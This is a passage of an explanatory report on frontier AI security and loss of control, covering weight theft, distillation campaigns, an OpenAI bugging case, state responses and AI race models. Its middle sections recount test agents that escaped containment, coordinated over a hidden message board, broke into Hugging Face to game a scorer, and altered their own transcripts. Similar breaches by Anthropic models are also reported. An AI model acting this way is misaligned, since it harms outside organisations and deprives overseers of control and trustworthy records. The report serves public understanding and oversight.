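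On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who had commented on Unit 8200's model, has studied both companies' security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes her as saying on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

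In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. It told the Financial Times that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that governments and companies needed to keep working together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some using AI, according to Newsit.

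Despite the companies' weak security, there is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report* of April 2025, two consultants from the firm Gladstone AI said they had learned of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. They did not name the company or say whether the attackers got any model weights. A company might not notice such a theft, because a careful thief would copy the file and leave the original in place.

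### Copying a model through its answers

The accusations of distillation are more detailed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce alone, so a company has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together to catch such a campaign.

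Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. Only about 150,000, less than 1 per cent, were attributed to DeepSeek, the company most people associate with the accusation. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service. OpenAI told lawmakers the same month that DeepSeek was also trying to copy OpenAI's models.

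The US government then adopted the companies' case. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of accounts for "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share information about such campaigns with American companies (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, that distillation was the core of their development strategy, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. This is a weaker charge than directing the campaigns, and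 the agencies did not claim that the Ministry of State Security ran them.

DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025) indicates how much ability a developer can acquire this way. The company lawfully distilled R1 into smaller open-weight models, including an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights, which it trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The Alibaba model then solved 73 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 80 per cent for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved only 47 per cent. By that standard, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have been plenty, although raw exchanges are less useful than selected examples.

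An older experiment, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its confident style but closed little or none of the gap on tasks that their examples did not cover well. Billions of tokens are well under 1 per cent of the tens of trillions of words that a large model needs, so distillation cannot replace the first and most expensive stage of training. It can transfer much of a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding, to a developer that has already built a good model. Neither experiment tested long hacking operations, the skill that matters most to an intelligence service.

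A developer can distil only a model that it can query, so a company can protect its best model by withholding it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The company loses sales by doing this. Hiding a model's intermediate reasoning also helps, but the three agencies wrote that Chinese companies had found ways to extract it.

The Chinese government has answered most of the accusations. The foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory, according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek did not immediately respond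 to CNN's questions in April.

The ministry is right about the technique, and American companies also build on Chinese work. The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing a product on a Chinese open-weight model. But the developer of an open-weight model invites others to use it, whereas Anthropic bars users in China and says the accused companies gained access through fraudulent accounts. The technique's neutrality does not answer that charge. Whoever is right, Chinese intelligence services benefit from anything DeepSeek learns, because they can download its models for free.

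### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. That model costs $24 on Amazon. The company's leaders used the room for their own meetings and to brief government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

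On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors allege that a camera recorded him looking behind the television and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag. They also cite questions that someone asked a chatbot, through his wife's account, about building and hiding a recorder. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, a charge that carries up to five years in prison.

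Investigators later found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors date those meetings to the whole of September, but OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder only about two days before its staff found it. If both are right, most of the recordings came from another device or an earlier installation. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. It did not mention plans, and prosecutors say many of the recorded talks may have involved trade secrets. His phone also held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership, The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports.

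Nobody has shown that a state was behind the recorder. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and that a member of the royal family had tried to recruit him for an AI project. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left open in October whether he wanted to help a foreign government or his own business prospects. In November they said they knew of no evidence of espionage, and the judge who released him on bail on 24 November said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan's lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government. According to Asianet Newsable, Clayton cited the case in October as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not call it state-sponsored.

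Even if the motive proves purely commercial, the case shows how an insider with cheap equipment can get around defences designed to stop hackers. It also fits poorly with the idea of a contest with declared rivals, since Saudi Arabia is an American partner whose state-backed AI company has invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI.

### Protection in exchange for access

On 21 July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American intelligence services had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign spies, had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism drew resources away from it after 2001. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier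 companies. The White House has told the national security agencies to help protect American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

The committee could not test these witnesses' judgement in public against a count of spies caught or missed. Some of the witnesses also want larger budgets or tougher policies towards China. Their main point is still hard to dispute, because a private company cannot intercept a foreign ministry's messages to find out whom the ministry has recruited.

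The companies need such warnings, and the services want access to the companies' models. Feith proposes a "security compact" in which the government would supply classified intelligence on threats, help vet staff and investigate incidents, while the companies would meet serious security standards. A company that works with the NSA on its defences also has a reason to show it new models, because the agency has to know what a model can do before it can judge how hard a rival will try to steal it. The commitments that Anthropic made when Lutnick lifted his controls on Fable 5 already covered both security and early access.

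The argument for closer ties between AI companies and the government is that companies are outmatched by the states trying to steal their models. Anne Neuberger, who once worked at the NSA, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", and Rosen thinks they need classified threat assessments to do so. Arnold (2025) goes further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, arguing that the government should treat the laboratories as strategic national assets. He has written at length about the harms of excessive secrecy, but he argues that voluntary disclosure will not protect the models in time, because they improve in months while secure data centres take years to build.

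Rosen says, however, that stronger security would slow the work because it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers and limiting what employees can see, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. If these measures meant that 12 months' progress took 15 months, a company would make only 9.6 months' progress in a year, and its lead over a rival six months behind would shrink to 3.6 months. Without the measures, the lead would stay at six months if nobody stole the model and fall to zero if somebody did. On these figures, the measures preserve more of the lead on average only if the chance of a theft that year exceeds 40 per cent. A government that cares more about keeping the model from a hostile service than about the size of the lead would accept the delay at a much lower risk.

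The exchange can also work against its own purpose. RAND advises companies to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, but every copy an intelligence service runs on its own network is another one to guard. The services can be hacked too, as the suspected breach of CIA and FBI networks suggests.

Measures to protect American models could harm ordinary customers and foreign researchers. To stop distillation, Feith wants companies to check customers' identities more strictly, monitor their use and share intelligence with the government. This could let the intelligence services see what ordinary customers ask a chatbot. Vetting could also turn into suspicion of anyone born abroad. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at a House hearing in June cautioned against broad anti-China measures.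 AI companies depend on foreign researchers, so driving them away would help rivals that want to hire them.

A company that relies on the NSA for its defence will also find it harder to refuse the agency's other requests. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies reason to worry about this, though the NSA has apparently been more flexible. Congress could reduce the pressure by separating defensive help from early access to models. The FBI already warns banks and power companies about foreign hackers without asking to use their products, and it could warn AI companies on the same terms. Early access would then need its own justification and rules, including what the intelligence services may keep and whether they may use that access for spying.

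## Agents that broke into real systems, and the fear that companies will lose control

A company can lose control of a model even if nobody steals it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website AI developers use to share models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and OpenAI noticed only six days after the attack ended. Governments had discussed the possibility of this kind of failure for years, and now they had an actual case to examine.

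### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to see everything they could do, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

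The fullest account of their behaviour comes from three outsiders who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. In five days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

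Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake by OpenAI, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. The investigators found that they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers they had got by cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives the motive as stealing the test's solutions, which the investigators found mattered less.

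In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because the results might help the other agents. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs to carry out experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' own scores.

The large number of agents made such behaviour much more likely to appear. If only one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board by itself, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is 86 per cent (1 − 0.9999^20,000). Once the board existed, joining in was common. Of 533 agents active on it as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 per cent soon took part. A developer that tests agents one at a time could miss both effects.

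### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the behaviour began in May.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
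| 5 July | A second alarm; OpenAI takes the compromised system offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
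| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Although OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it knew, it was slow to find out. Its staff had seen the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on such warning signs.

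Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and for several days investigators did not know whose AI agent was responsible. A foreign intelligence service could have left much the same evidence. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

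The cause was partly a badly built test and partly the models' own conduct. OpenAI had set impossible tasks and left agents a shared system they could use to communicate. But an agent that behaved as its developers wanted would have reported that the task was impossible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend) as of security. The research model was also trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board. It may have learned then that looking for such a channel helps, and if so, sealing the test better would not remove the habit.

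Outsiders can check only part of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the three investigators to concentrate on 7 to 13 July. The escapes in May and OpenAI's own response were outside their scope, so only OpenAI has explained why staff let the June test continue. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they took no payment and wrote that any important removal was marked with a note.

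### Other companies and other targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured tests. That explains how the models could reach real systems, but leaves open whether they should have recognised that the systems were real and stopped. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

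In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer, the Associated Press reported, and within hours it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI says the pause was prompted by an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and published a report within about five days, a much better response than in the spring.

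METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. Most were presumably much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. METR wants companies to log every case and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including why the agent misbehaved and how its training led it to do so.

### Were these losses of control?

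The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly acted against OpenAI's wishes, which is the first part of losing control. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could reliably stop or correct them. The company owned the computers they ran on and could have ended the test at any moment, but the attack stopped without OpenAI doing anything to stop it. The agents had no way to keep themselves running, and by the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of all the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell as a result, and also because the search had produced little that helped the agents cheat. Hugging Face cut off their remaining access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who studied its report.

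OpenAI was less able to correct the agents than to switch them off. It closed one route out on 5 and 6 July, but agents found another within two days of the tests resuming. OpenAI therefore failed to control them "reliably". It lost control for a few days because it was not watching them, although it could still have switched them off.

The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. Control is lost passively when people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or complex, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are hurrying them. It is lost actively when the system itself undermines their control. The decision to let the June test run on looks passive, but there was also an active element because agents altered the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations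 in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

In none of these incidents did a system escape for good. To do so, it would have to obtain computers that its developer does not own, or hide well enough that nobody looks for it. Yet the incidents make it harder to accept a company's assurance alone that it can contain its models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers think better security alone will not fix this. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

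### What the intelligence services say

MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned of the danger nine months before the attack. In his annual speech on 16 October 2025, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, spoke of future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully to avoid scaremongering and was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. He added that AI might never "mean" harm, but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. He also described ordinary misuse, including terrorists using AI for propaganda and states using it to improve cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025).

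His warning prompted a question in the House of Lords about what the government was doing. The Library's briefing for that debate, in January 2026, said experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control, although some had shown rudimentary versions of the abilities needed to do so. Those abilities had become more advanced by July.

McCallum returned to the subject on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he said that people had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and that MI5 was giving the alignment problem serious attention. He announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which will work with the National Crime Agency and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

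It is uncertain how much time the new centre will spend on loss of control. Among the ways people could misuse AI, McCallum gave the most weight to biological weapons. He also described a fourfold rise in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China, according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). Those threats already have victims and will take up the same analysts' time. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, welcomed the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), and her example was a news presenter that Islamic State supporters had generated with AI.

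Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, describes the danger differently. In an interview on 16 October, he talked about foreign spies, open models in the wrong hands, and attacks on water and electricity supplies. Frudd of The Epoch Times reports that he wants to protect those systems and keep ahead of "nefarious actors". In all of these examples, a person or a state causes the harm. The June warning from the Five Eyes agencies, which Britain and the United States both signed, was also about attackers who use models.

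The difference matters for policy. If the main danger is an adversary with a better model, the obvious answer is to go faster. But going faster gives developers less time to notice an alarm like the one on 27 June, which is a problem if the main danger is a model they cannot supervise. Only McCallum has publicly warned about the model itself. The two men may be closer in private than in their speeches, since McCallum has not called for a slowdown and Clayton has said that the United States must "lead responsibly".

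### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The American government responded to the incidents first with an agreement and then with a committee. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the companies would in effect police themselves.

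An outside auditor could still be useful. The investigators at OpenAI learned a lot in six days, and an auditor with permanent access might have questioned the decision to let the June test continue. But OpenAI chose which dates the investigators would focus on, and a company that can withdraw from a voluntary accord keeps much of that power over its auditor.

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The name follows an executive order that directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The other leaders he named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought Anthropic over its contract. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super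 Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian model testers.

The Force first met on 15 October. It set up committees on reporting and responding to incidents, on protecting critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, Asianet Newsable reports. It also outlined a plan to carry out the accord. The president's science advisers, led by David Sacks, will study the risks with help from Nobel laureates. Sacks led the opposition to the longer government testing period in the draft of Executive Order 14409, so he will probably be sympathetic to companies when he weighs the evidence.

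The Force's work on incident reporting is the most relevant to the events of July. It is to review how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. If a rule had required companies to report within three days whenever their agents broke the limits of a test, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, three days after the alarm of 27 June and eleven days before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the rule had covered only damage outside the company, OpenAI would have had nothing to report until after the break-in. A deadline also does little if the staff on duty do not recognise an incident when they see it.

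Britain had received similar advice a year earlier. According to the House of Lords Library, a RAND report commissioned by the British government and published in July 2025 recommended a shared definition of loss of control, clear procedures for raising the alarm inside companies, protection for whistleblowers, and consideration of mandatory reporting. Most of these measures would have been relevant to OpenAI in June.

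The Force's report is due 120 days after the Force was created, around 1 February 2027. Its known results so far are mostly plans and committees. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memorandum is about foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful ends. That focus is poorly suited to an attack that nobody intended. Prosecutors could pursue a company for carelessness only if some law made that kind of carelessness an offence.

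### Could the same thing happen in secret?

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and it was free to disclose it publicly. Secret government work often lacks both of these protections. The NSA's classified benchmark tests the same ability as ExploitGym, and the agency would also have to run models without their usual safeguards to measure that ability fully. If an agent exceeded its orders while working against a foreign ministry, the ministry would not contact the NSA about it. It would probably assume that the attack was deliberate, and the agency would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

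Several critics have made parts of this argument. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake in the NSA's assessments. Anthropic based its case for limits on military use partly on Claude's unreliability. METR's demand for independent investigations is about companies, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an agency that investigates itself. No case of an agent escaping inside a secret programme is publicly known. This is weak evidence either way, given how long GCHQ kept its greatest success in cryptography secret.

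The best evidence concerns passive loss of control, and comes from the cursory human checks on targets from Israel's Lavender system. Officers could have rejected the system's results but mostly did not. The military knew the error rate and accepted it, so this was poor supervision of a tool it wanted to use, not a system acting against its wishes. Still, the public learned of it from journalists with anonymous sources, not from an official inquiry.

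Intelligence services have protections that OpenAI lacked. A model that only summarises documents on a secret network has no internet connection to exploit. That protection disappears when the service uses an agent to hack, because the agent has to reach foreign systems. The shortage of chips also limits how many agents an agency can run at once, which makes a swarm of 1,200 less likely for now.

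In the United States, inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress may see secrets withheld from the public, but they can only investigate what somebody brings to them. At OpenAI, the people in charge of responding to incidents did not understand the message board even after their own staff had found it, and an intelligence agency's overseers are further from the machines than those people were. The overseers would need technical investigators with security clearances, and the right to read agents' transcripts without asking the agency which dates to look at. OpenAI gave its three visitors more than a thousand unedited transcripts. No intelligence service is publicly known to have given outside investigators anything comparable.

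## The United States and China: each side's fear that the other will lose control

When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could tell the company what had happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, investigators in Beijing would have had to decide whether an American intelligence service was behind the break-in.

A government can fear two outcomes of a rival's AI programme. The rival may build and keep control of a system far stronger than anyone else's and use it to dominate other countries. Or it may lose control of its system, which could then harm every country, including the rival itself.

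Fear that a rival will succeed and fear that it will lose control of its AI call for different policies. A government that fears the rival's success will try to get ahead, deny it chips and perhaps sabotage its work. If the government fears a loss of control, it wants the rival's developers to test carefully and have time to do so. It might share safety methods, promise to report accidents and avoid putting the rival under pressure. Many measures help with one fear and make the other worse. Export controls on chips slow a rival down, but they may also tempt it to skip tests to make up the time. A shared method of testing models could prevent an accident but also help the rival build a better model.

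Spies also need different information to assess each fear. They can learn much about what a rival's models can do, and so whether it will pull ahead, by testing the models it releases. To judge whether the rival will lose control, they have to know how well its developers supervise unreleased models, for instance whether staff act on alarms. OpenAI's own on-call staff misjudged the alarm of 27 June, and a foreign spy who read the same alert might have misjudged it too.

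### What the two governments say

American officials mostly express the fear that China will get ahead in AI. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Jay Clayton expressed the same worry when he spoke of the risk of not being first. President Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country could keep its lead over China (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*).

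Bessent has also addressed the second fear. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he said talks with China could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Trump is more relaxed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

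China's president, Xi Jinping, puts human control of AI first. During his visit to Washington in September, he said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", Mint reports. He repeated the point when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that he called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China also wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI.

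Xi's wording doesn't specify who might lose control or what China would do to prevent it. It also suits China's interests, since a country that is behind benefits from a slower race. The leading country has its own interest in presenting speed as a duty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries, which could leave commanders with less time to exercise the control Xi asks for. Xinhua is a state news agency, so its reports are good evidence of the official position but not of any disagreement behind it.

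In public, officials on both sides describe loss of control as a shared danger and seldom, if ever, predict that the other country in particular will cause it. American officials would find it awkward to make that prediction about China, because the best-documented incidents happened at American companies, although this may only mean that American companies disclose more. The public does not know what each government's intelligence services say about the other in secret assessments.

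Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks only partly support the claim about China. He asked the two governments to do more together, though he did not ask for a halt or a treaty.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that includes both fears. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

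Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The paper calls *e* enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1. The fear that a rival will succeed is therefore *e*, and the fear that it will fail is 1 − *s*.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − D. The follower compares two expected values:

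- accept defeat: *s* × (1 − *e*)
- overtake: just under *s* − D

It does better to stay behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − D, which simplifies to *s* ≤ D/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, D/*e*)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability. They give the same reason, which is that the follower's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

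With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it stays behind. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the follower would get 0.25 by accepting defeat and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and the leader would lose. The leader can choose complete safety if its lead is 0.5, but it takes no precautions if it has no lead.

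Since safety (*s*) depends on the lead (*D*) divided by the enmity (*e*), halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead. The paper assumes both teams have the same *e*, but the derivation uses only the follower's. A leader can therefore take more precautions if the country behind it does not expect defeat to be ruinous. If the United States leads, reassuring China about what it would do with its lead would make the American programme safer.

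The model simplifies by assuming that the winner takes everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, that every team suffers equally from one, and that each team chooses its safety level once. In practice, a losing team can also release a dangerous system, and safety work sometimes makes a product better. Nobody knows how to convert a lead measured in months into a value of D, so the model cannot predict the chance of a disaster.

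With more than two teams, D is the leader's advantage over the second-place team. An American company's closest competitor is often another American company, as when OpenAI and Anthropic overtook each other on the British hacking tests. In that case, a large national lead over China would not give the leading company room to be cautious. To have that room, the company would need to fear its American competitor less or agree on common rules with it.

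### What spying does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. They compare three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster for two teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the maximum in the first column. The higher the maximum, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners.

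| Maximum capability | *e* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that does not know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. According to the paper, a team may not know even its own capability, since researchers can know their resources well and still have little idea how hard the remaining problems are.

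Intelligence services already know a fair amount about their own country's programme, so successful spying by both sides would move the race from the fourth column of the table to the last. That move lowers the danger in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the other two. The paper's finding is therefore a weaker argument against spying than it first appears. It also does not cover the case in which only one side's spies succeed.

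*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies a similar model to states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. In the model, information about rivals can reduce competition if states discover they are far apart, or intensify it if they discover they are close. The second row of the table shows both effects. Without information, each team picks a safety level of 0.5. Once the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which exceeds 0.5 in only a quarter of races, so those races become safer and the rest become more dangerous.

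Emery-Xu and colleagues also vary how decisive a race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The older model describes an extreme case, in which the higher score always wins, however small the difference. If the country that comes second in AI can catch up a few months later, the pressure to cut corners is weaker than in the older model. An official who tells the public that coming second would be a catastrophe is claiming that the race is decisive, and people who believe it will accept more risk.

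Intelligence errors can also raise the chance of disaster. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and *e* is 0.5, so the leader could choose *s* = 0.8. If its intelligence service exaggerates the rival's progress and reports a lead of 0.1, the leader will choose *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster will rise from 20 to 80 per cent. A service has reasons to exaggerate, because it is blamed more for missing a threat than for overstating one, and a stronger rival helps it argue for a larger budget.

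Spies might learn how carefully a rival is developing AI, as well as what its systems can do. Learning that the rival's developers were careful might calm a government that had assumed the worst. Evidence that they ignored warnings would worry it more, and might lead it to consider stopping them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would stop a rival's dangerous AI project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks researches AI safety, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief whose think tank warned the American intelligence services in 2024, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

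In their view, both fears give a state reason to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished. A rival that builds a vastly more powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether it controls the AI or loses control of it, and a state that waits may be too late to stop it. Each side knows the other has this reason to act, so neither makes an open bid for dominance.

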